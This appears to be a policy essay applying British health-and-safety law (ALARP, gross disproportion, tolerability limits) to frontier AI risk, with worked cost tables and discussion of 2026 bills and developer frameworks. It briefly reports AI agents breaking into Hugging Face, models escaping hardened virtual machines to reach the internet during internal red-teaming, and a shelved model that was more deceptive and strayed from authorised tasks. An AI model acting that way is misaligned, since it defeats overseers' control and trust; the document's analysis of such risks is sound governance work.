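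More access to the company does not necessarily settle the question. In November, after Anthropic had given it extensive private data, METR published two further assessments, both of the danger that AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

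Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a developer cannot use evidence to prove its case in court if it keeps that evidence to itself.

METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in May, when it concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of a "very low" risk from models automating research. Even if such a claim is correct, a duty holder has to supply a good argument for it.

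### Estimate the risk and publish the range

A developer can estimate the risk anyway, as Righetti did for engineered viruses, and publish the whole range with the reasoning behind it. A verbal estimate also covers a range but doesn't show it, since one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 1,000. If the phrase describes the yearly chance of an event that would kill 10,000 people, the spending limit for a safeguard that halves the risk is £5 billion on the first reading and £100 million on the second.

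The main objection is that the numbers would look like measurements when they are guesses. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Developers report the results of alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. A company could choose whatever figure suited it, and a regulator would have little basis for choosing another.

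A developer can partly address this problem by publishing its reasoning, so that outsiders can change a doubtful input and see how the result changes. Cotra, who objects to opaque judgement, asks for this too, and an unexplained rating of "low" is at least as opaque as a number. HSE similarly wants analysts to state their assumptions openly and concentrate on the uncertainties that matter.

If the range of estimates is too wide to settle whether a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate, as Righetti's was for the six-month delay, the burden of proof can help decide whether the developer should take it. A developer that can show gross disproportion on only some of its plausible estimates, with no good reason to prefer those estimates, has not proved its defence and should take the measure. However, developers that report their uncertainty honestly may then have to take more measures, which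 gives them a reason to publish narrower ranges than they believe.

### Rank the measures without an absolute number

A developer can also compare safeguards with one another, starting with those that are cheap and likely to work. HSE did something like this in 1993 at Pinner Fair, which brings about 50,000 people into a few streets on the edge of London. HSE staff watched workers put up the rides, run them and take them down, and compared what they saw with codes of practice and similar events. They ranked the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high" to decide which improvements should come first, without having to estimate the yearly chance of a fatal crush. The organisers adopted several measures, and a year later HSE found significant improvements.

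A ranking shows which safeguard should come first, but not whether the developer may leave out the last one, which is what the British test determines. With only a ranking, a developer could take the three cheapest measures on its list and claim to have done enough.

It can answer this by working backwards from the cost of each measure to the smallest risk that would make it compulsory:

**break-even risk = yearly cost ÷ (disproportion factor × value of preventing a fatality × share of risk removed)**

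The table uses a disproportion factor of 10 and values each death prevented at £2 million. The last column gives the break-even risk as the yearly chance of an event that would kill 10,000 people.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even deaths a year | Equivalent yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More filtering of training data | £1 million | 5% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Monitoring | £20 million | 50% | 2 | 1 in 5,000 |
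| Six-month delay | £2 billion | 50% | 200 | 1 in 50 |

The developer now needs to know only whether it can show that the risk is below the figure in the last column, not what the risk is. If its own experts disagreed by a factor of a hundred, it would find this very hard to show for the filtering or the monitoring. Whether it could show this for the delay is much more arguable.

Ranking measures still requires an estimate of how much risk each one removes. Testers can measure how well a filter blocks requests about viruses, but it is much harder to estimate how much a training method reduces the chance that a model has hidden aims. A ranking therefore tends to favour measures against familiar dangers that are easy to test. The developer also can't compare a safeguard against misuse with one against loss of control without some idea of which danger is greater. Developers have less to observe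 when making these judgements than HSE's staff did at Pinner, where they could watch the crowds.

A developer can reduce this bias by ranking the safeguards against each danger separately and adopting the best few for each. It may then spend too much on a danger that turns out to be minor, but the loss is small if the measures are cheap.

### Treat ignorance as a reason to wait

The most cautious view is that a developer should not proceed unless it can show the risk is tolerable. HSE's version of the precautionary principle gives this some support. HSE invokes the principle when two conditions are met. First, there is good reason, based on either evidence or a plausible account of how the harm would happen, to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote. Second, nobody can evaluate the possible outcomes with enough confidence to continue the assessment. Loss of control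 arguably meets both conditions.

Under the 1992 United Nations definition of the precautionary principle, which HSE quotes, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is an argument for adding safeguards, but it does not automatically forbid the activity, so a developer could accept it and continue training its model.

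In rare cases, HSE goes further and considers a ban if it can find no reasonable control that anyone could be confident would work. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it was a potent carcinogen that turned directly from a solid into a vapour, which made exposure very hard to control. HSE also said it would not license a reactor of the type used at Chernobyl, because under some conditions the nuclear reaction would speed up as the cooling water turned to steam, which made the design unacceptable however rarely those conditions might arise.

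Critics can reply that such a rule would stop almost any powerful technology in its early years, when nobody has the data to estimate its risks. Developers might be able to get some of that data only by building the technology. HSE reports the criticism that planning for the worst case can systematically overestimate risks, alarm the public and impose disproportionate costs. A developer that stopped alone would also leave the work to rivals that might be less careful.

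A narrower rule would avoid much of this. HSE requires a plausible account of how the harm would happen, which excludes speculation. A developer could also pause only the step for which it has no credible control. For example, it might keep selling its current model and study the next one in isolation, without giving the new model access to the internet. The ban on 2-naphthylamine remained acceptable partly because manufacturers had alternatives. A developer that holds back a new model usually has an alternative too, the previous model, so its customers lose only what the new one would have added.

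The developer should also say in advance what evidence would end the pause. HSE warns against "paralysis by analysis", in which the need for more information becomes an excuse for not deciding. A company can use that excuse to delay a safeguard, or a regulator to delay an approval. But if Cotra is right that the science is still at an early stage, nobody may be able to name such evidence yet, and a temporary pause could last for years. Whether society should accept such a long pause is a broader question than which safeguards to require. When HSE faced a similar question about nuclear power, it confined itself to the safeguards and left Parliament to weigh the benefits against the risks.

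## Is there a level of AI risk that no cost can excuse?

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an event that kills 10,000 people, and the developer can reduce that risk only by withholding the model. Withholding it would prevent an average of 100 deaths a year but cost the developer £5 billion a year in lost sales (assuming again that such losses count). At £2 million per death prevented and a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend at most £2 billion a year to prevent those deaths. The gross disproportion test therefore allows it to release the model without reducing the 1 in 100 annual risk.

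The test allows this because it only decides which measures a duty holder must take. To forbid an activity because the remaining risk is too high, the law needs a tolerability limit, such as the ones in HSE's triangle. Scaling HSE's Canvey Island criterion up to 10,000 deaths gives a limit of 1 in a million a year, and this model's risk is 10,000 times that limit.

HSE's limits on individual risk would not rule out the model. Even if all 100 expected deaths a year were among Britain's 70 million people, each person's yearly risk would be about 1 in 700,000. That is slightly above the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable, but far below its upper limit for the public. A limit for AI would therefore have to cover societal risk.

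HSE's figures are not much help in choosing a limit for the worst cases. Its limit of a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death for each member of the public would, taken alone, allow a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of human extinction. The Canvey Island criterion, scaled up to 8 billion deaths, would allow a yearly chance of 1 in 800 billion. HSE designed neither limit for this purpose, and the second is 80 million times stricter than the first.

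### What developers use instead

Frontier developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do something dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that these thresholds show harm is possible but often leave out external factors that affect how likely it is. In the earlier example, with 200 would-be attackers a year, one model added 1 in 50,000 to the yearly risk of a biological attack. With 1,000 attackers, the same model would add 1 in 10,000, but it would be no closer to the threshold because its capabilities would be the same.

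Companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. In the 2025 versions of their frameworks, Meta used thresholds to decide when to stop a release or development, while Anthropic and OpenAI used them to require stricter safeguards for more capable models. Meta's approach is closer to a tolerability limit, because under the other one a company can usually go ahead once it has the required safeguards.

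Developers also increasingly use marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. This makes sense for a single decision, because withholding a model prevents very little if criminals can already get the same help from another. But if the baseline is a competitor's model or the company's own previous one, it rises with every release.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack was 1 in 10,000 before AI. Five developers each promise not to release any model that raises the current risk by more than a tenth, and every model they release raises it by the full tenth.

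| Models released | Yearly chance of an attack | Rise caused by the latest model | Risk compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9,100 | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 1 in 3,900 | 10% | 2.6 times |
| 20 | 1 in 1,500 | 10% | 6.7 times |
| 40 | 1 in 220 | 10% | 45 times |

After forty releases, the risk is 45 times its original level, even though no developer has broken its promise. *Open Problems* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

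European transport regulators use a similar comparison more safely. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system may carry no more risk than the best existing one. New railway signalling usually replaces the old, so the total risk stays level or falls. But a new AI model often adds to those already in use, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, so the total risk can rise even if each new model meets the standard.

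### Limits in the American bills of 2026

The American aviation regulator says that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Buhl and colleagues gave an illustrative limit of a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. This is a hundred times stricter than the scaled Canvey Island criterion.

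The bill that Anthropic drafted and showed to members of Congress in October 2026 sets numerical thresholds for the severity of harm. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

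Press accounts of the draft don't say how probable the harm must be, so the word "imminent" would matter a great deal. The model with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing 10,000 people far exceeds the threshold for deaths, but a judge might well decide that the harm was not imminent. Anthropic had earlier proposed, in its policy framework, blocking models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That wording would cover this model more easily.

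The draft also lets the cost of blocking a model excuse its risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from *not* blocking it. The government would also have to make the case against the model, whereas under British law the duty holder must justify the risk.

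A government with the power to block models could use it against companies it dislikes, which is a reason to involve a court. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of being targeted by a "capricious executive branch". But a court need not weigh the developer's losses to check whether officials estimated the risk honestly. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

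Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, large developers would write and publish their own frameworks, including their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The very largest would also have to hire licensed independent verifiers, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). A verifier could confirm that a company had kept to its limit, but that would offer little reassurance if the company had set the limit at 1 in 100. The bill directs a Commerce Department official to make rules on what the frameworks must contain, and those rules could perhaps restrict which limits a company can choose.

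A third bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Like capability thresholds, the phrase "capable of" refers to what a system can do, so read literally it would cover a model that could cause a catastrophe but almost certainly won't.

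### The demand for a number

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, is the most direct criticism of developers for not stating a limit. They wrote it for a series of personal views published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligent AI. They reviewed versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks dated from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept.

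Collman and colleagues found the closest thing to such a statement in OpenAI's 2023 framework, and thought it accepted far too much risk. It allowed the company to continue developing a model that it still rated "high" risk after safeguards. That rating included models that could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a biological or chemical threat. Several companies have since changed their frameworks. OpenAI's May 2026 version refers to "acceptable levels" of residual risk, but that phrase is of little use unless the company also says what the levels are.

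Their deeper objection is to how companies build these frameworks. A company lists the dangers it can foresee, sets a threshold for each, and in effect treats everything else as negligible. Anthropic, for example, promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. But the same document left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand them well enough. Small omissions can also add up. If twenty neglected dangers each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 1 in 100.

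Collman and colleagues therefore want each company to estimate its total risk, including the chance that it has failed to anticipate a danger, that its tests have missed a capability, or that its safeguards won't work. They think the company should then halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds the expected benefits.

This rule is weaker than a tolerability limit in that large benefits can justify a high risk. Suppose the model that causes 100 expected deaths a year also speeds up medical research, saving an expected 200 lives a year. The benefits exceed the risk, so the rule lets the developer continue, whereas a limit like HSE's would forbid the model unless the circumstances were exceptional. Collman and colleagues also ask companies to state the highest residual risk at which they would still go ahead. That would be a real limit, but each company would set its own.

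They expect honest figures to show that most frontier development is reckless, because they think building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. A reader who thinks the danger is much smaller could still agree that companies should state the risk they are willing to impose.

### Would the number mean anything?

*Open Problems* warns that a numerical score can hide some of the uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use it to compare different kinds of risk. Loss of control has no relevant historical data, and harms such as discrimination are hard to express as a risk estimate.

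The problem gets worse as the limit gets stricter. An aircraft engineer can justify a failure rate of one in a billion by combining rates that are individually easy to measure. If each of three independent systems fails in one hour out of a thousand, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A model's safeguards are rarely so independent, because a prompt that makes the model fail may also make a monitor built from a similar model fail. Testing alone can't establish such low rates either. To be 95% confident that the chance of a failure in any given year is below one in a million, a tester would need to observe about three million years without a failure.

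Collman and colleagues reply that even a guess is useful if it is roughly the right size, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance. They accept rough estimates, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe through routes nobody has anticipated. They also note that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop.

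Their reply is convincing when the risk is high. If the limit is 1 in a million and a developer's own experts give estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the model fails whichever expert is right. Precision matters only when the estimates fall on both sides of the limit. In that case, a regulator could require the developer to show that even the higher estimates are below the limit. If the limit were very strict, this would in effect ban any model that the developer could not show to be incapable of serious harm. Some people would welcome that, but legislators should know about this effect before they set such a limit.

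Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit also tempts developers to underestimate the risk. Collman and colleagues think competition already pushes companies to avoid honest assessments of their total risk. They suggest that companies unwilling to publish their figures disclose them in closed sessions to auditors and regulators who can recognise a poor estimate and have the power to halt the work.

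### Dividing the limit between models

Even a strict limit on each model's risk can allow a high total risk. If companies release twenty models a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year it is in use, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the first year is about 1 in 500. If every model stays in use, there are 200 by the tenth year, and the chance of at least one catastrophe over the decade is about 10%.

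These sums assume that the risks are independent, which probably makes the total too high. A terrorist needs only one model, so twenty equally helpful models do not create twenty times as many terrorists. Models trained in similar ways may also share a flaw, which makes it less likely that at least one will fail but more likely that several will fail together.

Risk limits for chemical works can mostly be set one plant at a time, because a family living beside one plant is usually far from the others. But everybody is exposed to every widely used AI model, so a limit for AI should start with a person's total risk and divide it among the models. If twenty models equally shared a total of 1 in 10,000 a year, each could add no more than about 1 in 200,000.

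Giving every model an equal share of the permitted risk would be simple but easy to exploit, because a company could get a larger allowance by releasing four small variants instead of one model. Giving each company a fixed share would prevent that, but would leave nothing for a newcomer unless the others gave up part of theirs. A regulator could instead allocate the risk in order of application, but this would reward companies for rushing. It could also give larger shares to the models with the greatest public benefit, but it would then have to judge which models those were.

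The same problem arises within a single model. According to *Open Problems*, developers tend to accept or reject each kind of risk separately and rarely explain how they judge the total. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe through each of biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, its total risk is about 3 in 10,000. Some industries allow one risk to increase if another is reduced to compensate. Under that rule, a developer could offset weaker protection against biological weapons with better protection against hacking, even though different people might be harmed.

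### Who should set the limit

In American aviation the regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures. Koessler and colleagues would likewise give regulators the main role for AI, while the Commons business committee wants the government to decide and be accountable to Parliament. *Open Problems* also describes proposals to consult the public, for example through panels that represent different groups.

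Developers know the most about their models, so they have to supply much of the evidence for the risk estimates. But knowing that a risk is 1 in 10,000 does not qualify anyone to decide that other people should bear it. A legislature could set the total risk allowed and leave a regulator to divide it among models and revise the shares as companies release more models.

Anthropic's draft bill would rule out this arrangement. Hashim reports that under the bill the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, and only Congress could make the rules stricter, because the bill would override state laws on frontier AI. California's recommendations of November 2026 instead call for baseline standards set by the state, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

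But no single state or country can control the total risk. If British companies released two of the year's twenty models and Parliament cut the permitted risk of each of those two from 1 in 10,000 to zero, the chance of a catastrophe would fall only from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 556. Britain could ban foreign models that exceeded its limit, but people elsewhere could still use them to make a virus that spread to Britain.

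## Do the forgone benefits of delaying or withholding a model count as costs?

The examples so far have let a developer count lost sales from delaying or withholding a model as a cost. HSE's rules define the sacrifice as what the duty holder itself gives up to reduce the risk, so they cover only some of the developer's losses and almost none of anyone else's.

HSE lets a duty holder count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure, as well as the output lost when the measure slows the work. If a factory has to shut while engineers fit the measure, the owner can add the cost of the shutdown, but should keep it low by fitting the measure during planned maintenance where possible. According to HSE's checklist, an owner who rejects a measure mainly because of lost production should show that fitting it during planned maintenance would not change the decision. The owner subtracts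 any savings from the total, such as the cost of equipment damage that the measure prevents.

HSE ignores both a firm's finances and whether a project would still be viable with the safety measure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Under HSE's rules, either company could count the sales it lost through a delay as a cost, but could not argue that the delay would spoil its share offering.

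### Lost sales and late sales

When an oil platform stops for safety work, the oil stays in the ground and the company can sell it later. HSE therefore does not let the company count that oil as lost production. The company may count "interest" on the delayed income, its running costs during the work and any extra costs at the end of the field's life. This rule applies when the life of a plant depends on how long it operates rather than the calendar.

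Delaying a model's release may postpone its sales or lose them. If a developer moves its whole release schedule back by three months, each model spends as long on sale as before and the income arrives later. But if the next model will replace this one on a fixed date, the developer loses three months of sales. It also loses sales to customers who sign a long contract with a rival during the delay. Unused computing time is also more like lost production than oil left in the ground, because it can't be stored and used later.

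OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October 2026 involved several of these costs. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the pause stopped training and evaluation, as well as any use of the company's most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would restart only after confirming that the gap in its network was closed and testing the system further by attacking it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, later said the pause had a real competitive cost, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese news report.

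HSE would probably treat this as a temporary shutdown to put a safety measure in place, so the cost would count. But the training was only delayed, since it resumed in October. OpenAI could claim for idle machines and staff, less the value of any other work they did during those eleven days, and for sales that went permanently to rivals. It might not be able to claim the full amount. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face break-in had proved insufficient, so a prosecutor could argue that the company would have needed less downtime if it had done the work thoroughly the first time.

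The cost of a permanent safeguard is easier to estimate than that of a pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced an earlier two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. At that rate, a developer that spends £500 million a year on such computing would pay about £100 million a year for monitoring. OpenAI described the cost of its security work and research delays only as "great".

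### What users lose

HSE's checklist excludes costs that fall on other parties, including members of the public. Suppose a user would pay £20 a month for a new model that is worth £100 a month to them and costs £5 a month to run. If the developer delays the model by a month, the developer loses £15 and the user loses £80, but only the developer's £15 counts as a cost under the checklist.

Excluding the benefits that users lose can produce odd results. A developer that gives its model away loses no sales from a delay, so it might have to wait when a company with the same number of paying users would not. Still, the exclusion follows from the purpose of the defence, which is to excuse the duty holder from a burden that would fall on it rather than on its customers.

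A court could take a wider view, because Lord Justice Asquith referred to the sacrifice involved in the measures without specifying whose sacrifice it was, and Lord Reid in *Marshall* considered the whole circumstances. Legislators can also change the rule. Fingleton's proposed regulations for nuclear power would make it relevant whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity, and Anthropic's draft bill would require a court to consider how blocking a model would harm its users and the public.

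### Lives the model might have saved

HSE does take account of deaths and injuries that a safety measure causes. If the measure only moves the same hazard onto other people, as the workshop fan does, HSE subtracts the added risk from the benefit. If the measure creates a different hazard, HSE treats that hazard separately. For example, scaffold fans are projecting platforms that catch falling objects before they hit passers-by, but the people who erect them might fall. The builder must reduce both risks as far as is reasonably practicable, but should not use the fans if the risk of falling, once properly controlled, is still greater than the controlled risk from falling objects.

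A delay might prevent five expected deaths from misuse when the model would have helped doctors save eight patients in the same period. A developer could compare that delay to a scaffold fan that kills more people than it saves, but the comparison is weak. A scaffolder putting up a fan risks a fall they would not otherwise have faced, whereas the patients were already ill. HSE measures a safeguard's effect against the present situation, which before a release is a world without the model. Its withdrawn note for inspectors also counted transferred risk only to the extent that the duty holder controls it, and an AI developer does not control the patients' illnesses.

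Withdrawing a model that people already rely on is different from delaying or withholding one, because it can create a new risk. If hospitals use the model to check scans and the developer switches it off overnight, doctors may miss tumours that they would have found the day before. The developer ought to reduce that risk, perhaps by keeping the model running for hospitals until they have a replacement.

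Developers have a better argument in the case of hacking, because the same model can help attackers break into a system and help defenders repair it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. The company's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that OpenAI used its strongest models defensively, as agents that attacked its own training environment and found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and reach the internet. A developer that withheld such a model from defenders would give up protection against the hazard it wanted to reduce, so HSE's rule for a transfer of the same hazard seems to apply.

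Under that rule, the developer subtracts the lost protection from the benefit before applying the disproportion factor. Suppose withholding a model would prevent ten deaths from attacks on hospitals but cause four that defenders could have prevented with it. The net benefit is six deaths prevented. At £2 million per death prevented and a disproportion factor of 10, the spending limit is £120 million. If the developer instead treated the four deaths as a cost of £8 million, the limit would stay at £200 million and the four deaths would take up only 4% of it. HSE's method is fairer because it gives all fourteen people the same weight.

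The developer would also have to consider giving the model to defenders first. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic release some models initially to selected partners. If hospitals and software companies can use the model while the public can't, most of the four deaths no longer count against delaying the general release.

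### Is a more capable model the essence of the business?

Withholding a model usually leaves less risk than any other option, and HSE tells duty holders to choose the option with the least residual risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. On its own, this rule could require a company to abandon its business. HSE therefore makes an exception for designs a company needs to achieve "the very essence or ethos of the business". Depending on the legal context, HSE could not reject such a design if that would stop the undertaking from going ahead, and could only ask how to reduce its risks. It expects these cases to be rare because most businesses can achieve their purpose in several ways. For example, a climbing school that cannot teach on flat ground can still choose a safer cliff.

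A frontier developer could say that it exists to build more capable models, and that a company restricted to last year's model would be in a different business. HSE also accepts that a process may need unusually dangerous components when nothing else will make the essential product. Similarly, a model capable enough in biology to design drugs may inevitably be capable enough to help design a virus.

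The answer depends on how broadly one describes the business. An AI company has many possible products if its business is selling useful AI, but only one if its business is releasing the most powerful model it can train. HSE does not explain who chooses the description. If companies could choose, each could define the essence of its business as whatever it planned to do next. HSE's refusal to license a reactor like the one at Chernobyl suggests a broad description, since a company that generates electricity could use a different reactor.

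OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 also supports the broad description. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI stayed in business and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers went without the improvements in GPT-6.1 for less than two months.

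Partial release is another option. In June the American government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns (Stan 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). Altman and Brockman have since proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company that proposes such limits can hardly claim that they would make its business impossible.

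Even if a court accepted the developer's description, the exception would be a weak argument against a delay, because a company that releases its model three months late still releases it.

The company reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed a standard. That standard works like a tolerability limit, so the decision did not depend on this kind of weighing, and the company did not have to estimate what its customers would lose.

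### A formula that includes the benefits

The 2025 paper *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* takes a different approach from HSE's rules on sacrifice and puts the benefits of a model into the measure of its risk:

**model risk = sum of (chance of a situation × chance of an output in that situation × impact of that output)**

Harmful outcomes count as positive numbers and desirable ones as negative numbers, so a model's benefits reduce its calculated risk. The duty holder calculates the total risk of every available option, including the existing way of doing the job, and chooses the lowest. Including existing practice is sensible because it can be dangerous too.

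In the worked example, a neural network sorts X-ray images of welds into sound welds and three kinds of defect. In a test on 246 images, it classified 231 correctly but passed nine defective welds as sound. The paper compares the network with an inspector who checks every image for £350 and is assumed never to make a mistake. In a hybrid system, the inspector checks only the images in which the network reports one of the two more serious defects. The table gives the expected cost per image, including repairs and failures.

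| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Not fully penetrated | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The inspector is cheaper for defective welds, because a missed defect can lead to an expensive failure. The hybrid is much cheaper for sound welds. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid becomes the better choice overall once about 84.5% of the welds are sound.

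If 90% are sound, the hybrid costs about £391 per image and the inspector £500, so the hybrid is the better choice under the formula. But on the paper's figures, about £175 of the £391 is the expected cost of failures from defects the hybrid misses. The inspector would prevent all of these failures for roughly £285 more in inspections and repairs, about 1.6 times the harm avoided. If that harm were injuries to people, the British test would probably require the inspector, just as it would probably require the extra guard on the metal press, where the ratio was the same.

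The formula is an ordinary cost-benefit analysis with a disproportion factor of one. The paper applies the same logic to testing and treats the risk as ALARP once further tests would cost more than they are worth. For 100 images of welds that are not fully penetrated, that point is £5,107. Three of the paper's five authors have HSE affiliations, but HSE's guidance would require spending beyond this point until the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

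A formula like this is also easier to apply to weld inspection than to a frontier model. The network and the inspector do the same job for the same company, which can test both, but nobody can run a similar test to find out how many patients a general-purpose model will save.

### Who should weigh the benefits?

The best reason for counting social benefits is that ignoring them can make people worse off. A regulator that considered only misuse could hold back a model for months to prevent five expected deaths while fifty people died because they lacked a treatment the model would have helped to find. Those fifty deaths matter no less because a rule about hazards excludes them from the calculation.

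Speculative benefits could rule out almost any delay. Suppose a developer claims a 1% chance that its new model will promptly lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. A three-month delay would then lead to an expected 250 deaths, far more than the five it would prevent. If the real chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected number is 2.5, and the delay is worth considering. No test can distinguish these two probabilities, and the developer gains from choosing the higher one. Estimates of catastrophic risk may be just as uncertain, but the developer bears the burden of proof, so doubt about the benefits should count against the developer.

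A model's benefits are irrelevant to the case for many safeguards. A filter that blocks requests about making viruses leaves nearly all medical research untouched, so the treatments expected from the model are no reason to leave it out. A developer should count against a safeguard only the benefits that safeguard would remove. Comparing the model's total benefits with its total risk doesn't show that the developer has done enough.

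Society can weigh the total benefits when it decides whether to tolerate the activity at all. HSE's paper on nuclear power says that major projects distribute risks and benefits unevenly. A dam, for example, endangers the people who live near it, while others further away get most of the benefit. HSE thought that society could settle such questions only "by public discussion and through our representative institutions". Collman and colleagues' rule, which compares the risk of a whole approach to AI with its expected benefits, also applies at this stage.

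HSE did not separate the two stages perfectly. The same paper describes the middle region of the triangle as where the duty holder reduces risk as far as practicable, "bearing in mind the benefits flowing from its acceptance". A developer could quote that phrase to support counting social benefits, although HSE's later and more specific rules on sacrifice exclude them.

The Commons business committee found that Britain has not made that earlier decision for frontier AI, so if a regulator excluded social benefits from the gross disproportion test, perhaps nobody would weigh them. Parliament could fix this by deciding what level of risk the benefits justify. That seems better than asking each developer to estimate the social value of its own product, especially when the people who gain from the product may not be the ones it endangers.

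### When a rival would release a similar model

If one company delays a model, customers and criminals alike may be able to use a competitor's instead. Axios reported that in August OpenAI was slowing its work, while Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. A delay by one company might therefore have little effect on either the benefits or the harms to society.

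Suppose that, with no competitors, a delay would cost users £1 billion and prevent five expected deaths. If 60% of both the users and the would-be attackers switched to an equally capable and equally protected rival, the delay would cost users £400 million and prevent two expected deaths. It would be inconsistent for the developer to count the rival in only one of these figures, for example by assuming that attackers would switch but users would not.

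The effect of a delay also depends on rivals' safeguards. If the competitor's model is better protected, attackers who switch to it are less likely to succeed, so the delay prevents more deaths than it would if the two models were equally well protected. If it is worse protected, the delay could increase the risk. A developer would need good evidence for that claim, because otherwise every company could excuse its release by pointing to a more careless competitor.

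A company that delays a model alone makes a larger sacrifice than one whose rivals must delay too, as in the earlier example of five developers testing for hidden aims. 凤凰网 reports that Altman and Brockman want common safety standards partly so that cautious companies are not put at this disadvantage.

### A three-month delay, counted in different ways

Suppose a developer has a model ready for release. It expects to sell the model for a year and earn £2 billion more, after running costs, than it would from its older model. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will misuse the new model during that year to kill 10,000 people, or ten expected deaths. Three months of further testing and repairs would cost £30 million and halve this risk. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10, the spending limit for preventing five expected deaths is £100 million.

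If the whole release schedule moves back, the developer receives its £2 billion three months late. Interest at 3.5% a year comes to £17.5 million, and the £30 million for testing brings the cost of the delay to £47.5 million. If the next model still arrives on its original date, the developer loses £500 million of sales. The limit also rises, to £125 million, because attackers have less time to misuse a model that is on sale for only nine months.

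Users would get another £4 billion of value from the model over the year, beyond what they pay. The developer also claims the model would save three patients during the three months.

| What the developer counts | Cost of the delay | Spending limit | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sales, all late | £47.5 million | £100 million | Yes |
| Its own sales, a fifth of the three months' sales lost to rivals | £144 million | £100 million | No, but narrowly |
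| Its own sales, three months lost | £530 million | £125 million | No |
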